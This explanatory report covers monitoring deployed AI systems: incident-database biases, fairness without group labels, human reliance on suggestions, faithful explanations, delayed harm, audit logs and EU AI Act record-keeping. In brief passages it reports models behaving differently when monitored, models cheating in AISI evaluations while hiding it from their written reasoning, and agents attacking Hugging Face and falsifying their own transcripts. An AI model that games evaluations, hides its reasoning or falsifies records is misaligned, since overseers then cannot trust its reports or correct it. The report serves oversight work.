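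Changes to reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. In June 2025, NHTSA set a minimum level of property damage for reporting less severe crashes involving self-driving vehicles and cut down on duplicate reports. Reported crashes could fall after that date even if the vehicles crashed just as often.

### AI incidents that reach the news

For most other AI systems, the public has to rely on databases that collect incidents from the news. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters that an incident must pass to appear in one: someone must recognise the harm as an AI failure, a report must reach the public, the database must pick up that report, and the incident must fit the database's definition.

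The effects of these filters multiply. If a dramatic failure is three times as likely as a quiet one to pass each of the first three filters, it is 27 times as likely to be recorded. A shocking answer from an American chatbot that spreads on social media has a good chance of being recorded. A biased decision that comes to light only through a lawsuit is less likely to be, and someone who never learns that software rejected their application can't report it at all.

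Comparing databases does not solve the problem, because they share a source, news reports. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 9,705 entries from three of them, including 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 7,027 from the OECD's incident monitor. Differences in how they collect reports could account for much of that gap, and the same incident may appear in more than one database. If all three recorded a rise in chatbot incidents, the cause could be more harm or more news coverage of chatbots.

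*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that people submit only a very small fraction of the incidents in the news to the AI Incident Database, and almost all of the reports are in English. It concludes that the number of reports attached to an incident is not a reliable measure even of the attention it received.

These biases also affect comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examined 1,901 incidents to see whether companies had disclosed the relevant risks to investors. OpenAI was outside the main sample because it did not file reports with the US financial regulator, but it was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. However, ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and journalists watch it closely. Unless the count is adjusted for both, it can't show that OpenAI's systems fail more often than a smaller company's.

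### Faults that leave no report

A detailed account of a failure can show that a particular fault is possible and how it got past particular tests, but not how often such faults occur. Anthropic wrote that it does not usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. If it had kept to its usual practice, the public might have known only that some users were complaining about Claude. A company that has never published such an account may have had fewer faults or disclosed less about them.

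Published failures are also a poor guide to how well tests work, because faults that tests catch before release rarely become news. Suppose one company's tests catch 997 of 1,000 faults before release, while another's catch none of three. Each company could publish accounts of the three faults its tests missed, and their published records would look the same.

The early warnings in these accounts need the same caution. Once investigators know how a failure happened, they can usually find a tester's comment or an alert that pointed to it. Whether operators should have acted depends on how often similar comments and alerts turn out to be false alarms. OpenAI's alert of 27 June was an unusually clear case, since staff had already found agents doing something they were not supposed to. In early August 2025, Anthropic had only complaints that looked much like the usual variation in feedback, though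 the sharp rise in complaints on 29 August was a stronger signal.

Operators could measure some of this by recording every fault they find, including those they catch without announcing, and which methods found each one. Suppose that over a year users report 40 faults and automated tests find 30, with 12 found by both. The tests found 12 of the users' 40, or 30 per cent. If the tests found the same share of all faults, there were about 100 (30 divided by 0.3). Users and tests together found 58, so about 42 would remain undetected by either.

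Ecologists use the same technique, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations. It assumes that a fault's chance of appearing on one list does not depend on whether it appears on the other. Obvious faults are probably more likely to appear on both, which would make the estimate of the total too low. The estimate also leaves out any fault that neither method could find, such as flattery that users enjoy and no test measures.

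## Tracking fairness, reliance, explanation and harm in practice

Fairness, user reliance, explanation quality and harm are hard to track because the relevant events mostly happen outside the software, or the operator lacks the labels needed to interpret them.

### What people who monitor AI systems find difficult

Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked practitioners about these difficulties in three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and a larger one had 157 attendees. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, none later than June 2025. They sorted the attendees' comments and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring:

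| Kind of monitoring | Question it answers | Some of the main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Missing ground truth, detecting drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Logs scattered across many machines and services |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little insight into who the users are, what they want and how the system changes their behaviour |
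| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Models that may behave differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Complex and changing policies, little tracking of users who break the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | No agreed measures of benefit, harms too spread out to appear as incidents |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers have neglected how people interact with AI systems. That is plausible, but the number of comments also depends on whom NIST invited and what the moderators asked, so it is a poor guide to how serious each problem is.

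Many attendees did not know what to measure. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. For example, an operator with perfect records of response times but no records of its users' welfare may end up managing response times instead of welfare.

### How teams check their agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build AI agents how they evaluate them. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in live or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with known answers) and relied instead on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring.

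The study's best-known figure is that 74 per cent of deployed agents depend on people to check their output. On the same question, 52 per cent of respondents had a second model judge the output, and 42 per cent used fixed rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74 per cent shows how many use human checks, which is not quite the same as how many mainly depend on them. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered this one, so 74 per cent means 23 people. Even if those 31 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 55 to 88 per cent.

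Teams that used a model as a judge always combined it with human review. In two cases, the judge gave each answer a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, a team couldn't estimate how many errors its judge misses. For example, a judge might mark 1,000 of 10,000 answers as doubtful, and experts might find 200 of them wrong. If the experts also read a random 300 of the other 9,000 answers and find six wrong, the team can estimate that those 9,000 contain about 180 more errors, nearly doubling the total. This estimate is rough, since the sample is consistent with anywhere from about 70 to 390 errors.

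Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, when most agents worked under close supervision. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents now work much longer on their own, so the share of their actions that anyone checks has probably fallen.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a smaller interview study, covered 19 people who work on products based on language models in fields such as healthcare and law. It describes the qualities they have to assess as specific to each context and often hard to define. Fairness, reliance, explanation and harm all fit this description, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

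### Fairness when nobody recorded the groups

To compare a system's error rates for two groups, an operator needs to know the system's decision, the correct decision and the person's group in each case. It usually logs only the system's decision. Many companies never ask customers about their ethnicity or religion, and customers may not want to say. An overall error rate can then hide a large gap between groups, as in the earlier example of two groups with one logged average.

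A common remedy is to infer each person's group from something the operator does know, such as a surname or address. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two districts. Public statistics suggest that group A makes up 80 per cent of applicants in the first district and 30 per cent in the second, and that the rest belong to group B. The bank approves 60 per cent of applications from the first district and 40 per cent of those from the second.

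The bank could assign everyone to the larger group in their district and conclude that it approves 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B. Or it could divide each district's approvals in proportion to the groups' sizes, which gives about 55 and 44 per cent. The second method can't detect discrimination within a district, even though it looks more careful, because it assumes that the bank approves both groups there at the same rate.

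A safer approach is to calculate every result that the data allows. If a share *a* of a district's applicants are approved and a share *g* belong to group A, then the share who are both in group A and approved must lie between

max(0, *a* + *g* − 1) and min(*a*, *g*).

In the first district, between 400 and 600 of the approved applicants must belong to group A. In the second, between 0 and 300 must. Adding these together and dividing by the size of each group gives the last row of this table:

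| Method | Group A approved | Group B approved | A's rate minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign everyone to the district's larger group | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Divide approvals in proportion to group size | 55% | 44% | 10 points |
| Allow every possibility | 36–82% | 11–67% | −30 to +71 points |

The data is therefore compatible with a large bias in either direction. For example, the bank might approve 70 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B in the first district, and 60 and 31 per cent in the second. The true gap would then be 38 points, and both single estimates would be far too low.

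Kallus, Mao and Zhou developed the general theory in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2022). They showed that combining decisions from one source with group statistics from another usually can't determine the exact disparity, and worked out the narrowest range the data supports. The range shrinks when the inferred labels are more accurate. If the two districts were 98 per cent A and 98 per cent B, with the same approval rates, the gap would have to be between 16 and 24 points.

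When the range is too wide to be useful, the operator needs some real labels. If the bank asked a random sample of applicants which group they belong to, and 500 from each group answered, it could estimate the gap in approval rates to within about 6 points. But people who expect discrimination may be less willing to answer, so the bank would have to check whether its approval rate differed for those who declined.

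European law recently made it easier to collect such labels. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, extends an existing permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The permission used to cover only providers of high-risk AI systems (roughly, the companies that develop them). It now also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems.

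An operator may use the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be good enough. It must not give other parties access to the data, which seems to rule out handing the labels to an outside auditor. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, so an operator that wants to know a year later whether the bias has returned may have to collect labels again. The regulation states that the permission does not oblige the newly covered organisations to look for bias.

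### Outcomes that only some people can show

Even if the bank has recorded every applicant's group, it may not know which decisions were correct, since it learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the system's decisions determine which cases get a label.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
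| Approved | 400 | 200 |
| Approved and repaid | 380 | 190 |
| Refused | 100 | 300 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 0–100 | 0–300 |
| Share of all reliable borrowers refused | 0–21% | 0–61% |

In this invented example, 95 per cent of approved borrowers in each group repay, which makes the bank's decisions look equally accurate for both groups. But the bank doesn't know how many of the 300 people it refused in group B would have repaid, so it may have turned away most of the group's reliable borrowers or none of them.

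The bank could find out by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 50 people from each group, and 25 in group A and 35 in group B repay. It could then estimate that it normally refuses about 12 per cent of reliable borrowers in group A and 53 per cent in group B. Even allowing for chance, these figures are far apart. But 40 of the loans would go unpaid, which would cost the bank money and could leave the borrowers in debt. To limit the damage, the bank could make the loans small or lend only to people just below its usual threshold, though it would then learn less about people further below it.

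If applications reach loan officers at random, the bank can sometimes avoid the experiment by comparing strict officers with lenient ones. The lenient officers' extra approvals show how some of the people whom strict officers refuse would have behaved if approved. A bank that uses the same software for everyone cannot make this comparison.

Other systems have the same gap. A hospital learns little about how ill someone was if its software sent them home and they never came back. If the pharmacy's filter blocks an answer, nobody finds out whether it would have helped. Retraining a system on its own outcomes can make the problem worse, because the new version learns only from people the old version accepted.

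### Reliance and what an acceptance rate hides

Many of the agents in Pan and colleagues' study suggest an action for an expert to approve. The expert is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes, so the operator needs to know whether the expert is actually checking the suggestions. Operators usually judge this by the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that experts approve.

Suppose the pharmacy's software suggests a dose for each of 1,000 prescriptions, and 900 of the suggestions are right. One pharmacist checks them all, accepts the 900 right ones and rejects the 100 wrong ones. Another hardly reads them and accepts nine in ten, whether right or wrong. That pharmacist accepts 810 right suggestions and 90 wrong ones, so both pharmacists have an acceptance rate of 90 per cent.

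In general, if a share *c* of suggestions are right, and a person accepts right ones at rate *r* and wrong ones at rate *w*, then

acceptance rate = *cr* + (1 − *c*)*w*.

The operator wants to know *r* and *w* but sees only the total. Recording how long people take before they click would help a little, since nobody can check a prescription in half a second. But someone who pauses for two minutes might be thinking carefully or talking on the phone.

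Seeded errors measure *w* directly. The pharmacy could slip 40 wrong suggestions into the normal flow and count how many each pharmacist rejects. The careful one should reject all 40, and the careless one about four. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

If a pharmacist accepts a seeded error, another check must stop it before it reaches a patient. Seeded errors may also be more obvious than real ones, which would make pharmacists look better at catching errors than they are. And if real errors are very rare, frequent seeded ones may keep pharmacists unusually alert, so the pharmacy should add few of them and spread them out.

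Randomised checks can measure reliance without inventing errors. In one prescription out of 20, chosen at random, the software could ask for the pharmacist's own dose before showing its suggestion. Suppose the two disagree in 100 of these cases, and a second pharmacist with a reference book finds that the software was right in 70 and the first pharmacist in 30. If the first pharmacist switched to the software's dose in 63 of the 70 cases and 27 of the 30, they accepted its advice 90 per cent of the time whether it was right or wrong, which means they were deferring without judging. Switching in 63 of the 70 but only 3 of the 30 would show that they can tell good advice from bad. However, being asked first may make pharmacists think harder than they do about the other 19 prescriptions.

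Basir, who modelled deployed AI as a control system, proposed tracking reliance with this equation:

*r*(*t*) = *αc*(*t*) + *βE*(*t*) + *γI*(*t*).

Here *r*(*t*) is the user's reliance and *c*(*t*) is the confidence the system displays (both differ from the *r* and *c* in the previous formula). *E*(*t*) is how clear the system's explanations are, *I*(*t*) is how strongly the interface nudges the user, and the other three symbols are weights to be estimated from data. An alarm goes off if reliance rises too high or too quickly. Basir would measure reliance with meters that record acceptance rates, overrides and hesitation.

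This equation does not account for whether the system is right, so the alarm can pick out the wrong person. Suppose the pharmacy sets the alarm to go off when a pharmacist accepts more than 95 per cent of the software's suggestions, and an update makes 98 per cent of them correct. The careful pharmacist now accepts 98 per cent and triggers the alarm, while the careless one still accepts 90 per cent and does not trigger it.

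Basir's measure of autonomy, the share of decisions that get meaningful human review, has a similar weakness, because both pharmacists score 1 if every click counts as a review. Seeded errors could make the measure more realistic. If a pharmacist catches 30 of 40 seeded errors, and always catches an error when examining a suggestion, the score should be about 0.75. With only 40 seeded errors, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.59 to 0.87, but the estimate is still better than a count of clicks.

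### Explanations that are clear but wrong

An explanation can fail because people don't understand it or because it doesn't give the real cause of the decision. Comprehension tests, which Basir uses to measure clarity, can detect the first problem but not the second. If a bank told people that it refused them because their income was too low, when its software mainly went by their postcode, they could still get full marks on the test.

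Testing whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it gives the real cause of a decision, requires changing the supposed cause and checking whether the decision changes. A bank could take 200 applications that its software refused, citing low income, then raise the income in each and run them again. If the software now approves only 60, low income alone does not explain most of the refusals. If changing only the postcode reverses 140 of them, postcode is a better explanation. The test can miss causes when an application has two problems that are each enough for a refusal, because fixing only one would not change the decision.

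An engineer could test a chatbot in the same way. If the pharmacy's chatbot cites a particular leaflet for a dose, the engineer could remove the leaflet and ask again several times. If the answer stays the same, the chatbot probably didn't need the leaflet, though it may have learned the same dose in training. Reading the model's written reasoning can't replace these tests, because the models that cheated in AISI's evaluations often didn't mention the cheating in their reasoning.

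*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes that operators track, over time, the share of decisions for which no available method gives a good enough explanation. An explanation's quality score is based 50 per cent on the method's confidence, 30 per cent on how well two common explanation tools agree about which factors mattered, and 20 per cent on whether similar decisions get similar explanations over time.

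In a case study, a fraud detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day was 98.46 per cent accurate, but this figure did not show that 23 per cent of its decisions lacked a good enough explanation when regulators inspected it. The share was 62 per cent for transactions over $10,000, the category with the highest regulatory risk.

The score still doesn't measure faithfulness, because two tools can agree and both be wrong. Pathak cites earlier research in which a model built to deceive these tools produced harmless-looking explanations for biased predictions. There is also a problem with the case study's main claim, that the operator could have predicted the failure six months earlier. Pathak reports that the share of poorly explained decisions rose by 0.8 percentage points a week. Over a year that would be about 42 points, yet the final share was only 23 per cent.

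### Harm that appears later, elsewhere or in many small pieces

Operators usually learn about harm from complaints and incident reports, which work best when the harm is quick, obvious and clearly connected to the system. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed runs an agent that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. The team learns of the agent's mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. If harm takes six months to appear and the operator changes its model every two months, the evidence will concern a version three updates old.

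Much harm also happens where the operator can't see it, and asking users about it only partly helps. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. The pharmacy would do better to choose 500 customers at random, with their consent, and phone them a month later. But the calls would still miss people affected by the system without using it, such as a child whose parent followed its advice.

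Some harms are spread across so many users that no single case is evidence of them. Suppose 10,000 people ask the pharmacy's chatbot about painkillers, and 30 of them go to hospital with stomach bleeding within three months. Painkillers can cause bleeding whether or not someone uses a chatbot, so the pharmacy needs to know how many would have gone to hospital anyway. If 25 would have, the chatbot has harmed about five people, but none of the 30 can know whether they are among those five. The same rate among ten million users would mean 5,000 extra hospital visits, possibly with no incident reports.

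The best way for the pharmacy to estimate the 25 is to introduce the chatbot in some branches before others, in random order, and compare hospital visits among all the customers of each branch. Customers who never used the chatbot would be a poor comparison group, because people who ask about painkillers are more likely to take them. Comparing this winter with last winter would confuse the chatbot's effect with that of a bad flu season.

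Such a study would need about 170,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 30 visits per 10,000 people, and more if customers of the same branch tend to resemble each other. People in the branches without the chatbot can also ask ChatGPT, so the study would measure only what the pharmacy's chatbot adds. For an assistant that more than a billion people already use, it may be too late to find a comparison group for the product as a whole. Its operator can still release each new version to a random set of users first, and track what happens to them as well as what they click.

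### Tracing an action to the people responsible

When a system does cause harm, someone will ask who was responsible. Suppose an agent at the pharmacy cancels a customer's repeat order for insulin. To find out how this happened, an investigator would need records of:

- the request that started the task, and the person or program that made it
- the versions of the model, instructions and tools in use at the time
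- each tool call, with its arguments and result
- the permissions the agent had, and who granted them
- anyone who approved the action, and what the screen showed them
- who last changed the relevant settings, and who authorised the change

A single identifier has to connect all of these records, because they will probably be in different systems. Software the agent can't alter should write the records, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of some of their own transcripts.

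Ordinary monitoring tools cover only part of this list. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) describes LangSmith as the most widely adopted tool for tracing and debugging applications built on language models. LangSmith traces an agent's chain of steps and records the input, output, response time and token count of each call to the model. This would help an engineer see how the agent inferred that the customer wanted to cancel. But these records don't by themselves show who gave the agent permission to cancel orders.

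Research has the same gaps. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how to put responsible AI into practice in live machine-learning systems, selected from 2,590 database records and further searches. They found many designs for drift monitors, audit logs and records of where data came from, but few that connected what a system did with how it was built and who was accountable. Many of the studies proposed prototypes, but fewer tested them in realistic conditions. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), which analysed five papers in more depth, also found good monitoring at individual levels, from a model's internal activity to the processors it runs on, but little that connected the levels.

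Even a complete record can't establish who is to blame for a mistake. A manager might expect a pharmacist to approve 400 actions an hour, or one every nine seconds. If one of those approvals is a mistake, the pharmacist's name will be in the log, though the manager may be more responsible. An operator that records approvals should therefore also record reviewers' workload.

### What European law will require

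The EU's AI Act will make some of this record-keeping compulsory for high-risk systems, such as software that scores people's creditworthiness or ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisations that use it monitor how it operates.

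The article leaves most of the details open. Its more specific paragraph covers only systems for remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, presents similar record contents as minimum requirements for high-risk systems in general, including the period of each use and the identity of the people who carried out human oversight. A bank that followed this guide would keep better records than the article's general wording clearly requires.

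Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* states that providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. BAUER GROUP gives the same minimum for organisations that use the systems. Six months is enough to investigate a sudden failure, but many borrowers who default do so after a year or more, by which time the bank could have deleted the log of the decision to lend.

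Article 72 adds a duty to monitor systems after they go on sale. According to Standard Intelligence, which publishes compliance guidance, providers must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout a system's lifetime. Some of this data comes from the organisations that use the system, so a provider with many customers may notice a pattern of delayed harm that none of them would see alone. The duty will achieve little if those customers have measured only acceptance rates and complaints.

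The July amendments moved the start of the logging duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and hiring. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendments also postponed the Act's transparency rules for high-risk systems, which Pathak's paper describes as in force since August 2026.

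The amendments postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, but not Article 72 itself, so the monitoring duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply. They also dropped a plan for a compulsory monitoring template. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first logging duties begin.

Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A bank could therefore keep using a 2027 credit-scoring tool for years without the required logs. It is not obvious whether changing a system's instructions, such as by deleting a line as happened at the pharmacy, would count as a significant design change.

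### Signals and substitutes

An operator that wants to track these properties before the law requires it can start by collecting the following evidence:

| Property | Usual signal | Missing signal | Best available substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness between groups | Overall approval or error rate | Each person's group | Groups reported by a random sample of people, or a range calculated from public statistics |
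| Fairness to people the system refuses | Outcomes for people it accepts | What the others would have done | Accepting a few of them at random, or comparing strict and lenient decision-makers |
| Reliance | Acceptance rate | Whether the person examined the suggestion | Seeded errors, or asking for the person's own answer first in random cases |
| Clarity of explanations | Whether the system displayed one | Whether the person understood it | Comprehension tests with a sample of users |
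| Faithfulness of explanations | The explanation itself, or a quality score | The real cause of the output | Changing the stated cause and running the case again |
| Harm | Complaints and incident reports | What happened later, and what would have happened anyway | Introducing the system in random order and following people up |
| Responsibility for an action | Inputs and outputs of the model | Who allowed or approved the action, and what they knew | One identifier linking versions, permissions, approvals and changes to settings |
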